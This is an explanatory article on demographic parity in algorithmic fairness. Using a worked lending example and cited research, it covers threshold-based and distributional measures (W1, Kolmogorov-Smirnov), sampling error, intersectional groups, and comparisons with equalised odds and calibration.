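# Demographic parity for scores, regression and classification

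## Scores, groups and a worked population

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for predictive models. A model satisfies it when its output is statistically independent of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. If the output is a yes/no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, the approval rate must be the same for every group. If the output is a number, such as a probability of repayment or a predicted exam mark, the entire distribution of that number must be the same for every group.

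The criterion is popular partly for moral reasons and partly for convenience. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, that it is often the easiest criterion to work with mathematically and algorithmically. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the measures in a Python library, warns that people often misapply it.

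### From features to decisions

A predictor is a rule that uses the available information about a person, called features and written X, to guess an unknown outcome, Y. For a loan applicant, the features might be income and credit history, and the outcome might be whether the applicant repays.

Y is always a recorded quantity, and the record can differ from the idea behind it. Barocas and colleagues use the Federal Reserve's data on American credit scores from 2003 as a case study. Instead of default, the outcome one would expect, the data flag people who, during a set period, fell 90 days or more behind on at least one account or acquired a public record item or a new collection account.

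Many predictors first produce a score, R, on a continuous scale. The score may be a probability or a predicted value, such as a student's first-year college grades. Comparing the score with a chosen threshold then gives the decision, D. For example, the body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and a clinic might treat anyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. A person 1.76 metres tall who weighs 68 kilograms scores about 22, which is below the threshold. The index counts as a score even though nobody fitted it to data on diabetes and it predicts the disease rather poorly.

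A better score for the same purpose would be the average outcome among people who share the same features, E[Y | X = x], where the vertical bar means "given that". For a yes/no outcome, this is the share of those people whose outcome is positive. No other score computed from the same features has a smaller mean squared error.

The sensitive attribute, A, records which group a person belongs to. It can represent one characteristic or several. For example, each combination of sex and race can be its own group. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive.

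Leaving A out of the features does not make a score independent of it, because a model can reconstruct A from the other features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of browsing history. In the United States, visiting pinterest.com had only a small correlation with being female, far too small to identify anyone's gender, but many such weak signals together allow a fairly accurate guess. A predictor is "aware" if it may use A as an input and "unaware" if it may not. Unaware predictors can violate demographic parity by a wide margin.

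### The population

The same invented population will serve for the calculations throughout. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and gives each a score, roughly between 0 and 100, for the chance of repayment in per cent. Group A makes up 70% of the applicants. Its scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 60 and standard deviation 12. Group B makes up the other 30%, with mean 50 and standard deviation 8, so its scores are lower on average and also closer together. (The letter A on its own always means the attribute. In formulas, A = a picks out group A and A = b picks out group B.)

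The arithmetic does not depend on lending. The scores could equally be predicted exam marks, which would make this an example of regression, the prediction of a number.

The scores are also calibrated within groups, so in both A and B, 70% of people with a score of 70 repay, and likewise for every other score. Each group's base rate therefore equals its average score, about 60% for A and 50% for B. These rates are approximate because a bell curve has no upper limit, and about four in ten thousand members of group A would have a score above 100, which is impossible for a probability, but the effect on the results is negligible.

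Because the score is calibrated, it does not understate group B's prospects, at least as measured by the recorded outcome. Understated scores therefore cannot explain what follows.

If the lender accepts everyone with a score of 60 or more, half of group A clears the threshold, since 60 is that group's mean. For group B the threshold is 10 points, or 1.25 standard deviations, above the mean, and only 10.6% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The lender accepts 350 people from group A and about 32 from group B.

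The ratio of the base rates is 1.2 to 1, while that of the acceptance rates is almost 5 to 1. Part of the difference comes from group B's narrower spread. With a standard deviation of 12 instead of 8, group B's acceptance rate would be 20.2%. The share of people beyond a threshold depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its average.

Real scores show the same broad pattern. In Federal Reserve data on 174,047 people with both a score and an outcome, the distribution of scores depends strongly on race or ethnicity. Yet Barocas and colleagues find that people with the same score had reasonably similar repayment records across groups.

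### Distribution functions, quantile functions and independence

Two functions describe how scores fall within a group. The distribution function takes a score and gives the share of the group at or below it. For group A its value at 60 is 0.500 and for group B it is 0.894, so the acceptance rates above are simply one minus these values. In symbols, with Φ for the distribution function of a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

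F_A(r) = Φ((r − 60) / 12)  and  F_B(r) = Φ((r − 50) / 8).

The quantile function runs the other way. It takes a rank within the group, expressed as a share u between 0 and 1, and gives the score found there:

Q_A(u) = 60 + 12z  and  Q_B(u) = 50 + 8z,

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share u below it. For u = 0.9, z is about 1.28.

| Share of the group at or below | Score in group A | Score in group B |
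|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.6 | 39.7 |
| 25% | 51.9 | 44.6 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 75% | 68.1 | 55.4 |
| 90% | 75.4 | 60.3 |

A score of 44.6 puts an applicant at the tenth percentile of group A and the twenty-fifth of group B. Someone at the ninetieth percentile of group B has about the same score as the median member of group A. Comparisons between people at the same rank in different groups come up often in the mathematics of demographic parity.

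Two quantities are statistically independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. A card drawn at random from a full deck has a 1 in 13 chance of being a king. The chance is still 1 in 13 if you learn that the card is red, so colour and rank are independent. If the two red kings are removed from the deck, colour and rank are no longer independent, because a red card cannot be a king.

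For a score and a group, independence means that

P(R ≤ r | A = a) = P(R ≤ r)  for every score r and every group a.

Demographic parity requires every group to have the same distribution function as the whole population. The example fails this at r = 60, where the function equals 0.500 for group A, 0.894 for group B and 0.618 for all applicants.

The failure also shows in the makeup of the accepted and rejected groups. Group B makes up 30% of applicants, but 8.3% of those accepted and 43.4% of those rejected, so the decision carries information about the group. Had the lender made the same number of loans, 382, independently of group, about 267 would have gone to group A and 115 to group B.

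### The criterion and its names

A predictor satisfies demographic parity if its output is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, meaning that the distribution of predictions is the same in every group.

Demographic parity does not measure how good the predictions are. Its definition does not use the outcome Y, unlike the definitions of equalised odds and calibration within groups, the two main rival criteria. An auditor with a list of scores and group labels can therefore check for parity at once, without waiting years to see who repays. However, a lender who decides every application by coin toss also satisfies parity.

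Demographic parity has several names. "Statistical parity" is common, and Barocas and colleagues prefer "independence", which they write R ⊥ A. They and Fairlearn also list "group fairness" and "disparate impact" as synonyms, but both can mislead. "Group fairness" often refers to the whole family of criteria that compare groups, and "disparate impact" is a doctrine of American discrimination law, under which unequal selection rates are only the first step in a case. Demographic parity also has weaker and stronger versions, depending on whether it applies to average scores, a single decision or the full distribution of scores.

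### Where the idea came from

The criterion is older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in much of employment and in federally funded education, and standardised tests immediately came under scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the resulting search for a definition of a fair test. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary, who worked for Educational Testing Service, proposed that a test is biased if the grades predicted from it are consistently too high or too low for some group. Others objected and proposed their own definitions.

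In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington restated the competing definitions of fairness as conditions on the correlations between group, test score and outcome. He also introduced a "starkly simple" alternative, zero correlation between group and score, but did not discuss it at length. Hutchinson and Mitchell equate this alternative with what is now called demographic parity. Barocas and colleagues more precisely class it as a relaxation of demographic parity, because with two groups, zero correlation makes the average scores equal but allows the score distributions to differ in other ways. This research had largely ended by the close of the 1970s, with no agreement on which definition to prefer.

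Computer scientists took up the problem again some thirty years later. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) set the task of finding an accurate classifier whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. They were concerned that training examples may come from several sources with different labelling standards, or from a biased decision process, and that a classifier trained on them will reproduce the unjustified dependencies in its predictions. Independence was thus a way to correct for labels that someone already had reason to distrust. Much of the later dispute is about whether it is also the right target when the labels are sound.

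Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) wrote *Fairness Through Awareness* with online advertising in mind. A newspaper had reported that a credit card company was using detailed profiles from a tracking network to decide which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The paper formally defines statistical parity, allowing small departures, and draws out the two readings that the loan example illustrated: members of both groups are equally likely to receive any given outcome, and the outcome provides no information about which group a person is in. They defined parity largely to argue that it is inadequate on its own. They mainly proposed that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, although they also showed how to impose parity between groups while preserving that principle within each group.

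Whereas this earlier work concerned classification, Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) studied numerical predictions, in what they describe as the first study of linear regression under constraints on the effect of an attribute such as gender. They constrained the model's mean predictions or its residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual values, and tested the methods on crime prediction and on removing differences between batches of data. Equal means are a much weaker condition than independence. In the loan example, adding 10 points to every score in group B would equalise the averages, but group B would still have fewer people with very high or very low scores.

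Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, asked for the full condition, that the chance of a score at or above any cut-off be the same in every group. They focused on scores because employers, colleges and lenders mostly use tools that estimate a continuous quantity and leave the final decision to a person. Practitioners often resist software that recommends a yes or a no because it limits their autonomy. A continuous score has infinitely many possible cut-offs, each with its own constraint, so Agarwal and colleagues rounded the predictions to a grid. This leaves a finite number of constraints, with a small and controllable loss of accuracy.

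Demographic parity requires all groups to have the same distribution of predictions. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, argue that this can be too restrictive in regression and make predictions less accurate. They instead limit how far apart any two groups' distributions may be.

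## What demographic parity demands of scores, and how departures are measured

Demographic parity for a score comes in three strengths. Mean parity is the weakest and requires only that every group have the same average score:

E[R | A = a] = E[R]  for every group a.

Its measure is the difference between two groups' averages, which in the loan example is 60 − 50 = 10 points.

Parity at one threshold requires the same share of every group to reach a chosen score t:

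P(R ≥ t | A = a) = P(R ≥ t)  for every group a.

Its measure is the selection-rate gap, the difference between those shares. At the lender's threshold of 60, the rates are 50.0% and 10.6%, so the gap is 39.4 percentage points.

Strong demographic parity requires the score to be independent of the group, so that all groups have the same distribution function. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) named the condition in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*. Measuring departures from it requires comparing two groups' entire distribution functions. Two common measures are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest selection-rate gap at any threshold, and the Wasserstein distance W1, which is the average gap across thresholds.

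For a yes/no output, the three conditions are the same, because the average of a decision coded as 1 or 0 is the selection rate, and the selection rate determines the whole distribution. The conditions can differ only for scores, and papers on scores often don't specify which one they use. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the difference of averages and the gap at one threshold were both widely used under the same symbol, ΔDP. The difference of averages is also still the most common way to build parity into training, according to *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

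### Why equal rates at every threshold amount to independence

A score is independent of the group exactly when selection rates are equal at every threshold. The proof has two halves.

If the score R is independent of group membership A, then any statement about the score has the same probability of being true in every group. This includes the statement that the score is at least t, so selection rates are equal across groups at every threshold t.

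Conversely, suppose that the selection rates are equal at every threshold. One minus the selection rate is the share of a group scoring below t, so the groups have equal shares below every t. They also have equal shares between any two scores, because the share from 50 up to 60 is the share below 60 minus the share below 50. Intervals like these determine the probability of any set of scores, so the score distribution is the same in every group, and R is independent of A. For this last step, Agarwal and colleagues rely on the standard theorem that a distribution function determines the entire distribution of a real-valued quantity.

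The result matters in practice because thresholds change. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, point out that practitioners usually adjust the threshold while testing whether a model suits their needs. Han and colleagues give the example of a college where the numbers of places and applicants change from year to year. If its score satisfies the strong condition, the college can reset the threshold without checking parity again.

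The guarantee holds only when the same threshold applies to everyone. Han and colleagues also mention doctors who change the threshold for a diagnosis according to a patient's family history. If family history is more common in one group, diagnosis rates can differ between groups even when the scores satisfy strong demographic parity.

### Equal averages with unequal selection rates

Two hypothetical groups have normally distributed scores with mean 50, but the standard deviation is 5 in the narrow group and 15 in the wide group. Their means and medians are equal, and half of each group scores 50 or more, so parity holds at that threshold. But only 2.3% of the narrow group scores above 60, against 25.2% of the wide group. An employer who interviews everyone above 60 would select members of the wide group at eleven times the rate. New York City's audits of hiring tools compare the shares of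 each group scoring above the median, so they would report a ratio of 1 here.

Parity at one threshold doesn't imply equal averages either. In an example from Han and colleagues, the two people in one group score 0.35 and 0.55, and the two in another score 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group passes, so the gap in selection rates is zero even though the average scores differ by 0.1. At a threshold of 0.6, nobody in the lower-scoring group passes and half of the other group does, so the gap is 0.5 (the paper misprints it as 0.67).

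A correction aimed at one threshold can increase disparity elsewhere. Suppose the employer wants to select 10% of each of the groups with mean 50. In the wide group, 10% of people score above 69.2. Adding 12.8 points to every score in the narrow group puts 10% of that group above the same threshold, which equalizes the selection rates there. But the average scores, which were equal before, now differ by 12.8 points, and the average distance between people at the same rank in their groups rises from 8.0 to 13.8 points.

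Jiang and colleagues found the same effect in real data. One of their comparison methods adds a constant to all the scores in a group to equalise selection rates at a threshold of 0.5. On records from a bank's marketing campaign, with customers in five age groups, this method reduced the disparity at 0.5, summed over groups, from 0.135 to 0.018. However, the disparity averaged over all thresholds and summed over pairs of groups rose from 0.61 to 1.057. The averaged disparity also rose on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. On the other two datasets in the study, disparity fell by both measures.

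Some researchers want only mean parity. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) argue that the strong condition goes too far if the concern is a systematic difference in average predictions. It also constrains the spread, tails and shape of the distributions, which can make predictions less accurate even when the averages are already equal. They give the examples of credit scores and recommended salaries, where someone might want comparable averages across groups without requiring identical distributions.

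The appropriate condition depends largely on how the score will be used. If the score is itself an amount of money, such as a recommended salary, equal averages are meaningful because they give the groups the same amount per person. If the score will be compared with a threshold, equal averages guarantee almost nothing about who gets selected. Credit scoring is therefore a doubtful example of a use for equal averages, since lenders often use credit scores to accept or reject people.

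### The largest gap and the average gap

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two groups' distribution functions. In the loan example, this gap occurs at a score of 57.4. With that threshold, the lender would accept 58.5% of group A and 17.7% of group B, a difference of 40.8 percentage points, which is the largest that any single threshold applied to everyone can produce. The distance is therefore about 0.41.

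Published figures are not always comparable, because some authors compare each group with the whole population instead of with another group. Agarwal and colleagues do this and allow a separate tolerance for each group. By their definition, the distance in the loan example is 0.12 for group A and 0.29 for group B. Group A makes up 70% of the applicants, so the population's distribution is closer to group A's than to group B's.

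W1 compares people instead of thresholds. It matches the two groups rank by rank, the median of one with the median of the other and so on, and averages the absolute differences between their scores. In the loan example the difference at a given rank is 10 + 4z points, where z is the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. It is 10 points at the median, about 15 at the ninetieth percentile and about 5 at the tenth. The average is 10.0 points. (Squaring the differences before averaging leads to W2, which matters for finding the most accurate predictor.)

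| Measure | Loan example | Means of 50, standard deviations of 5 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 10.0 points | 0 |
| Selection-rate gap at 50 | 29.8 percentage points | 0 |
| Selection-rate gap at 60 | 39.4 percentage points | 23.0 percentage points |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| W1 | 10.0 points | 8.0 points |

W1 is nearly as large in the right-hand column as in the left, even though the averages there are equal.

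The two distances can also be very different. If everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in another scores 0.51, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 1, its maximum, because a threshold between the two scores would select all of one group and none of the other. W1 is only 0.01. A lender might reasonably ignore this difference when using the score to set interest rates, but not when using it to reject applicants.

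Both distances are based on differences between selection rates, which are small when few people are selected. At a threshold of 75.4, the lender would accept 10% of group A and 0.08% of group B. The gap is just under 10 percentage points, a quarter of the gap at a threshold of 60, but members of group A are now about 130 times as likely to get a loan. The ratio of the rates is more informative for highly selective decisions, and the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines uses a ratio. In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024) leave a ratio-based version of their measures to future work.

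### Why W1 is the average selection-rate gap

Suppose that someone picks a threshold at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected selection-rate gap is exactly W1. For scores between 0 and 1, the argument is

W1 = ∫ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)| du = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt = average over t of |P(R > t | A = a) − P(R > t | A = b)|,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

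The first equality expresses W1 through quantile functions. W1 is defined as the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other, and on a line, matching people rank by rank achieves this minimum. The last equality holds because a selection rate is one minus a distribution function, so the ones cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, and because integrating from 0 to 1 is the same as averaging over a threshold drawn uniformly from that interval.

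The middle equality is harder to prove, but a plot of the two groups' distribution functions makes it plausible. The horizontal axis shows the score, and the vertical axis shows the share of each group at or below that score. The horizontal distance between the curves at height u is the difference between the two groups' scores at rank u. The vertical distance at score t is the difference between their shares at or below t. The first integral adds up thin horizontal strips of the region between the curves, and the second adds up thin vertical strips, so both equal the region's area.

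The curves may cross, so in the formal proof Jiang and colleagues split the range at every crossing. On any stretch from t₁ to t₂, the area under an increasing curve F plus the area to its left, which is the integral of its inverse Q, equals t₂F(t₂) − t₁F(t₁). The two groups' curves meet at both ends of a stretch, so this total is the same for both. If F_A has more area beneath it than F_B, then Q_A has less than Q_B by the same amount. Neither difference changes sign within a stretch, so the integrals of the absolute differences are also equal. Summing over all the stretches completes the proof.

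In another example from Han and colleagues, five people in one group score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and six people in the other group all score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so mean parity holds. When the two groups are matched by rank, four fifths of the first group are 0.1 away from their counterparts and one fifth is 0.4 away, so W1 is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The total can also be computed by thresholds. For thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5, the selection rates are 20% and 100%, a gap of 0.8 over a width of 0.1. Between 0.5 and 0.9, they are 20% and 0%, a gap of 0.2 over a width of 0.4. The total is again 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16.

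Jiang and colleagues also prove a third interpretation, in which W1 measures how often decisions would change if everyone in group B received the score at the same rank in group A and the threshold were drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. Someone who moves from 50 to 60 gets a different decision only if the threshold lies between those scores, which happens 10% of the time. Averaged over group B, the chance of a changed decision is W1 divided by 100, or about 10%.

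The same quantity appears under several names. Jiang and colleagues sum it over pairs of groups and call this sum strong pairwise demographic disparity, so it tends to grow with the number of groups. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues say that a score satisfies distributional parity when the average gap is zero. *RECAST* (2026) calls W1 itself "threshold-invariant demographic parity disparity". Han and colleagues define the area between cumulative density function curves, or ABCC, as the integral of the absolute difference between the two distribution functions. They arrived at it by asking what a good measure of parity should do, and showed in an appendix that it equals W1.

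### What changed when Han and colleagues re-evaluated fair models

The difference of averages can never exceed W1, as both Han and colleagues and Becker and colleagues show. The difference of averages is the sum of the selection-rate gaps over all thresholds, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. W1 is the sum of their absolute values, so nothing cancels. The two are equal when the distribution functions never cross, meaning that one group's selection rate is at or below the other's at every threshold. If W1 is much larger than the difference of averages, some thresholds favour one group and some favour the other.

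Han and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on several datasets and compared the measures. One was an ordinary network. Another had a penalty during training for any difference between the groups' average scores. The third was adversarial, meaning a separate network learned to predict a person's group from the score while the scoring network learned to make that prediction fail.

On the Adult data, with race as the sensitive attribute, the ordinary network's average scores differed by 20.03 percentage points, and the area between the curves was also 20.03. The penalty cut the difference in averages, the usual measure, by 96% to 0.81, but it cut the area by less than half, to 10.79. The adversarial network reduced the area to 2.60, but its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 85.5% for the ordinary network and 85.3% for the penalised one.

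With gender as the attribute, the penalty removed 95% of the difference in averages and about half of the area on the Adult data. Results were better on other data, such as ACS-Income, a newer census dataset with 1.66 million records, where the penalty reduced both the gender difference in averages and the area from 7.97 to 1.60. Penalising the averages can therefore be enough to shrink the whole disparity, but checking whether it has done so requires comparing the distributions.

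Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy. Their results support this for the Adult data, where the method that lost little accuracy turned out to have removed only about half the disparity. The results are weaker evidence of how much accuracy is lost in general, because they compare just two methods of reducing disparity, and another method may achieve independence with less loss of accuracy than adversarial training.

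### Changing the scale of a score

W1 depends on the units of the score. If the lender halves all scores and lowers the threshold from 60 to 30, every decision stays the same but W1 falls from 10 points to 5. Dividing W1 by the length of the scale fixes this problem, and Becker and colleagues do so in one version of their measure.

Uneven rescaling is harder to deal with. Suppose the lender keeps a scale from 0 to 100 but squeezes the range from 30 to 90, which contains nearly all applicants, into 45 to 55, and stretches the two ends to fill the rest. The ranking stays the same, and an adjusted threshold would select the same people, but W1 drops from 10 points to about 1.8. Becker and colleagues, who work for the German credit bureau SCHUFA, warn that a company could hide a disparity this way. Uneven rescaling can also happen innocently, since the output of a logistic regression can be written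 as either a probability or the linear term underneath, and W1 differs between the two.

They solve this by weighting each threshold by the number of people who score there. They draw a person at random and use that person's score as the threshold, rather than drawing a threshold uniformly from the scale. The expected selection-rate gap then depends only on the ranking, so no increasing transformation can change it. It equals W1 computed after replacing every score with its percentile in the whole population.

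In the loan example this standardised gap is 25.6 percentage points, compared with 10 points for uniformly drawn thresholds. The uniform version is smaller because it includes many thresholds, such as 20 or 95, at which the lender would accept or reject nearly everyone and the gap is close to zero. The standardised version gives these thresholds little weight because few people have scores near them. It suits scores used only to rank people. If the score sets a price, a difference of 10 points has a direct meaning and plain W1 is the better choice.

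The Mann-Whitney statistic, an older measure also based on ranking, gives the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. It is 75.6% in the loan example and would be 50% under parity. But it is also 50% for the two groups with means of 50 and different spreads, so, like the difference of averages, it can miss a departure from parity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists it among the measures in earlier work, and instead trains a classifier to tell the groups apart. A classifier could learn that very high and very low scores usually come from the group with the wider spread.

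Han and colleagues propose another measure that rescaling cannot change, the area between the two groups' density curves, which runs from 0 to 2. It ignores how far apart the scores are, so if one group's scores were tightly bunched around 0.50 and the other's around 0.51, the area would be near the maximum of 2. This may explain why their adversarial network for gender on the Adult data cut the area between the distribution functions by 98% but the area between the densities by only 11%.

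Becker and colleagues also split the disparity by direction. In the loan example, more than 99% of W1 comes from thresholds at which group B has the lower selection rate. For the two groups with means of 50, the split is exactly even. The wide group has the higher selection rate at thresholds above 50 and the lower rate below 50, which a single total would not show.

### Sampling error

An audit examines only a sample of people, and samples differ by chance. Suppose a model selects exactly 30% of each of two groups in the long run, and an auditor examines 700 people from one group and 20 from the other. The measured selection rates will differ by about 8 percentage points on average, although the true gap is zero. Chance also inflates measured distances between distributions. If both groups' scores came from group A's distribution in the loan example, samples of 700 and 20 would typically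 give a W1 of 3 to 4 points.

These errors do not average out, because an absolute gap cannot be negative and noise around zero can only push it up. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that this biases measures summarising disparities across many groups upward, especially when some groups are small. The bootstrap, a common method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, worsens the problem by adding more noise, and the resulting intervals often miss the true value. Leaving out the small groups avoids the problem but excludes the people who may most need the check.

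*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that auditors who ignore uncertainty can mistake random fluctuation for bias or overlook small but real disparities in large groups.

One remedy is a permutation test, which Becker and colleagues use. The auditor shuffles the group labels in the sample, recalculates the disparity, and repeats this many times. Shuffled labels have no connection with the scores, so the results show how much disparity chance alone produces. If few of the shuffled disparities are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. A statistically significant disparity can still be small, though. In tests on 32,561 people from the Adult data, every disparity that Becker and colleagues tabulated was statistically significant, which they attribute to the sample size.

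Theoretical guarantees are too cautious for planning an audit. Jiang and colleagues bound how far the true disparity can exceed the measured one. With two groups and scores between 0 and 1, their bound requires about 28,000 people in each group to be 95% sure that the excess is at most 0.1, which is as large as the disparity in the loan example. Han and colleagues show that the squared error of their area measure shrinks in proportion to the sample size, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many people.

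### Continuous sensitive attributes

Some sensitive attributes, such as age or income, have no natural groups. Hardly any two people have exactly the same income, so there are no group distributions to compare. One option is to group people by range. Jiang and colleagues split the people in a German credit dataset at age 30, and the bank's customers into five age bands. But the measured disparity then depends on the cutoffs and leaves out differences within each group.

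Departures from mean parity can be measured without grouping. Let m(a) be the average score of people whose attribute is a. Mean parity holds when m is constant, and two measures show how much it varies. Generalised demographic parity is the average absolute distance of m(a) from the overall average score. The second measure, which Petrulionyte and colleagues call DPVar, is the variance of m(a) across the population.

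Both measures also work for ordinary groups. In the loan example, group A's average score is 3 points above the overall average of 57, and group B's is 7 points below it. Generalised demographic parity is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 points. DPVar is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21, about 15% of the total variance of the scores.

Estimating m is difficult when each value of the attribute occurs only once. The existing estimator for generalised demographic parity smooths over nearby values and evaluates the result on a grid, which is manageable for one or two attributes. Petrulionyte and colleagues had data on American communities with ten continuous demographic variables, and calculated that a grid with 18 values for each would have about 3.6 trillion points. They instead train a second model to predict the score from the sensitive attributes, and use the variance of its predictions. To check a finished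 predictor, they fit this second model on one half of the data and evaluate it on the other.

A DPVar of zero means only that average scores are equal. If scores had a mean of 50 at every age but were more spread out among older people, DPVar would be zero, while the share of people scoring above 60 would rise with age. Testing for full independence requires a measure such as maximal correlation, the highest possible correlation between a function of the score and a function of the attribute. It is zero only under independence. In the age example, the squared distance of a score from 50 would correlate with age, revealing the dependence.

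Nobody can search through all possible functions, so in practice this number is an estimate too. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes it as computationally demanding, with no established way to estimate it accurately for continuous attributes. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) estimates it with neural networks and adds, as a check, a measure based on dividing the attribute into groups.

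### Parity for sex and for race can hide a disparity in their combinations

A score can satisfy demographic parity for sex and for race, each taken separately, and still treat combinations of the two in completely different ways. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) illustrates this with a test that all Black men and all white women pass and everyone else fails. With 100 people in each combination, the pass rates are:

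| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| White | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can pass women and men at equal rates, and Black and white people at equal rates, while passing every white woman and no Black women. Kearns and colleagues named this fairness gerrymandering.

Stronger measures can also miss gaps between subgroups if they take one attribute at a time. Suppose that scores have a mean of 70 for Black men and white women and a mean of 40 for Black women and white men, with a standard deviation of 5 in all four groups. Women's scores are then an equal mixture of the two distributions, and so are men's, Black people's and white people's. Strong demographic parity holds exactly for sex and race taken separately, so W1 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance are zero for each attribute, but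 Black women score 30 points below white women on average.

Conversely, if every combination of sex and race has the same distribution of scores, then women as a whole have that distribution too, because theirs is a weighted average of identical distributions. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) makes this point for any number of attributes. The safe procedure is therefore to treat each combination as its own group.

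This quickly runs into the sampling problem. Two sexes, five racial categories and eight age bands make 80 groups, and each further attribute multiplies the number. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) observes that as the number of groups grows, group comparisons lose the statistical power that made them attractive. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* reports that with just race and ten-year age bands, many groups already contain a single person. An auditor has to decide which combinations to examine, and a finding of parity holds only for those.

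### Who gets which score, and whether the scores are accurate

Even exact parity for every combination constrains only how scores are distributed within groups, not who receives them. Suppose the lender takes scores that satisfy strong demographic parity and shuffles them at random among the members of group B. Group B's distribution is unchanged, so every measure in this section stays at zero. But the scores of group B's members are now unrelated to whether they will repay, so some reliable borrowers lose their loans to people who will default. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* similarly notes that some members of a group can receive unduly low scores as long as other members' high scores make up for them.

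Parity also does not require the scores to be accurate for anyone. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues predicted which American communities have high crime rates, defined as above the 70th percentile. A penalty on W1 cut their summed measure of disparity from 7.65 to 0.04 and the gap at a threshold of 0.5 to zero, but the error rate at that threshold rose from 11.6% to 31.3%. A model that never predicted high crime would also have no gap, and its error rate would be about the same, because about 30% of communities count as high-crime by definition.

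## How demographic parity differs from equalised odds and calibration

Equalised odds and calibration within groups take the outcome into account, whereas demographic parity does not. All three criteria are statements about independence involving the score R, the group A and the outcome Y.

| Criterion | What must be independent | A complaint that fits a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | R from A | The lender approves fewer people from my group. |
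| Equalised odds | R from A, given Y | The lender turns down more of the people in my group who would have repaid. |
| Calibration within groups | Y from A, given R | People in my group repay more often than others with the same score. |

### Equalised odds and calibration defined

Equalised odds, also known as separation, compares people who have the same outcome:

P(R ≥ t | Y = y, A = a) = P(R ≥ t | Y = y)  for every threshold t, outcome y and group a.

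For a yes/no decision about a yes/no outcome, equalised odds requires two rates to be the same in every group. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the lender accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the lender accepts. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. According to Becker and colleagues, if equalised odds fails, the score carries more information about the group than the outcome can account for.

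Calibration within groups compares people who have the same score:

E[Y | R = r, A = a] = r  for every score r and group a.

For a yes/no outcome, calibration requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group, and that this average equal the score. The first requirement alone is known as sufficiency. A credit score between 300 and 850 cannot be a probability, but it can satisfy sufficiency. If it does, replacing each score with the repayment rate found at that score would make it calibrated. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses "calibration" to mean sufficiency alone.

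Ordinary training often produces sufficiency by default, especially if the features reveal the group, so requiring it may change little. Sufficiency also does not rule out discrimination. Becker and colleagues point out that a score can satisfy it while giving a group's safe and risky members the same intermediate value. In the loan example, suppose the lender gave every member of group B a score of 50. Half of them would repay, so the score would be perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 60 none of them would get a loan.

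Checking equalised odds or calibration requires outcomes, which are known only for some people. A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it cannot calculate true positive rates from its own records without assumptions. It can still check whether accepted applicants with the same score repaid at the same rate in each group.

### A calibrated score with very unequal error rates

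In the loan example, half of group A clears the threshold of 60, and the average score of that half is 69.6. Because the score is calibrated, 69.6% of them repay, which is 34.8 out of every 100 applicants in the group. Sixty of those 100 would repay if they got a loan, so the true positive rate is 34.8 / 60, or 58.0%. The other 15.2 accepted applicants default. Forty of the 100 would default if they got a loan, so the false positive rate is 15.2 / 40, or 38.0%. The same steps give the figures for group B.

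| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would repay (base rate) | 60% | 50% |
| Accepted, out of all applicants | 50.0% | 10.6% |
| Accepted, out of those who would repay | 58.0% | 13.5% |
| Accepted, out of those who would default | 38.0% | 7.6% |
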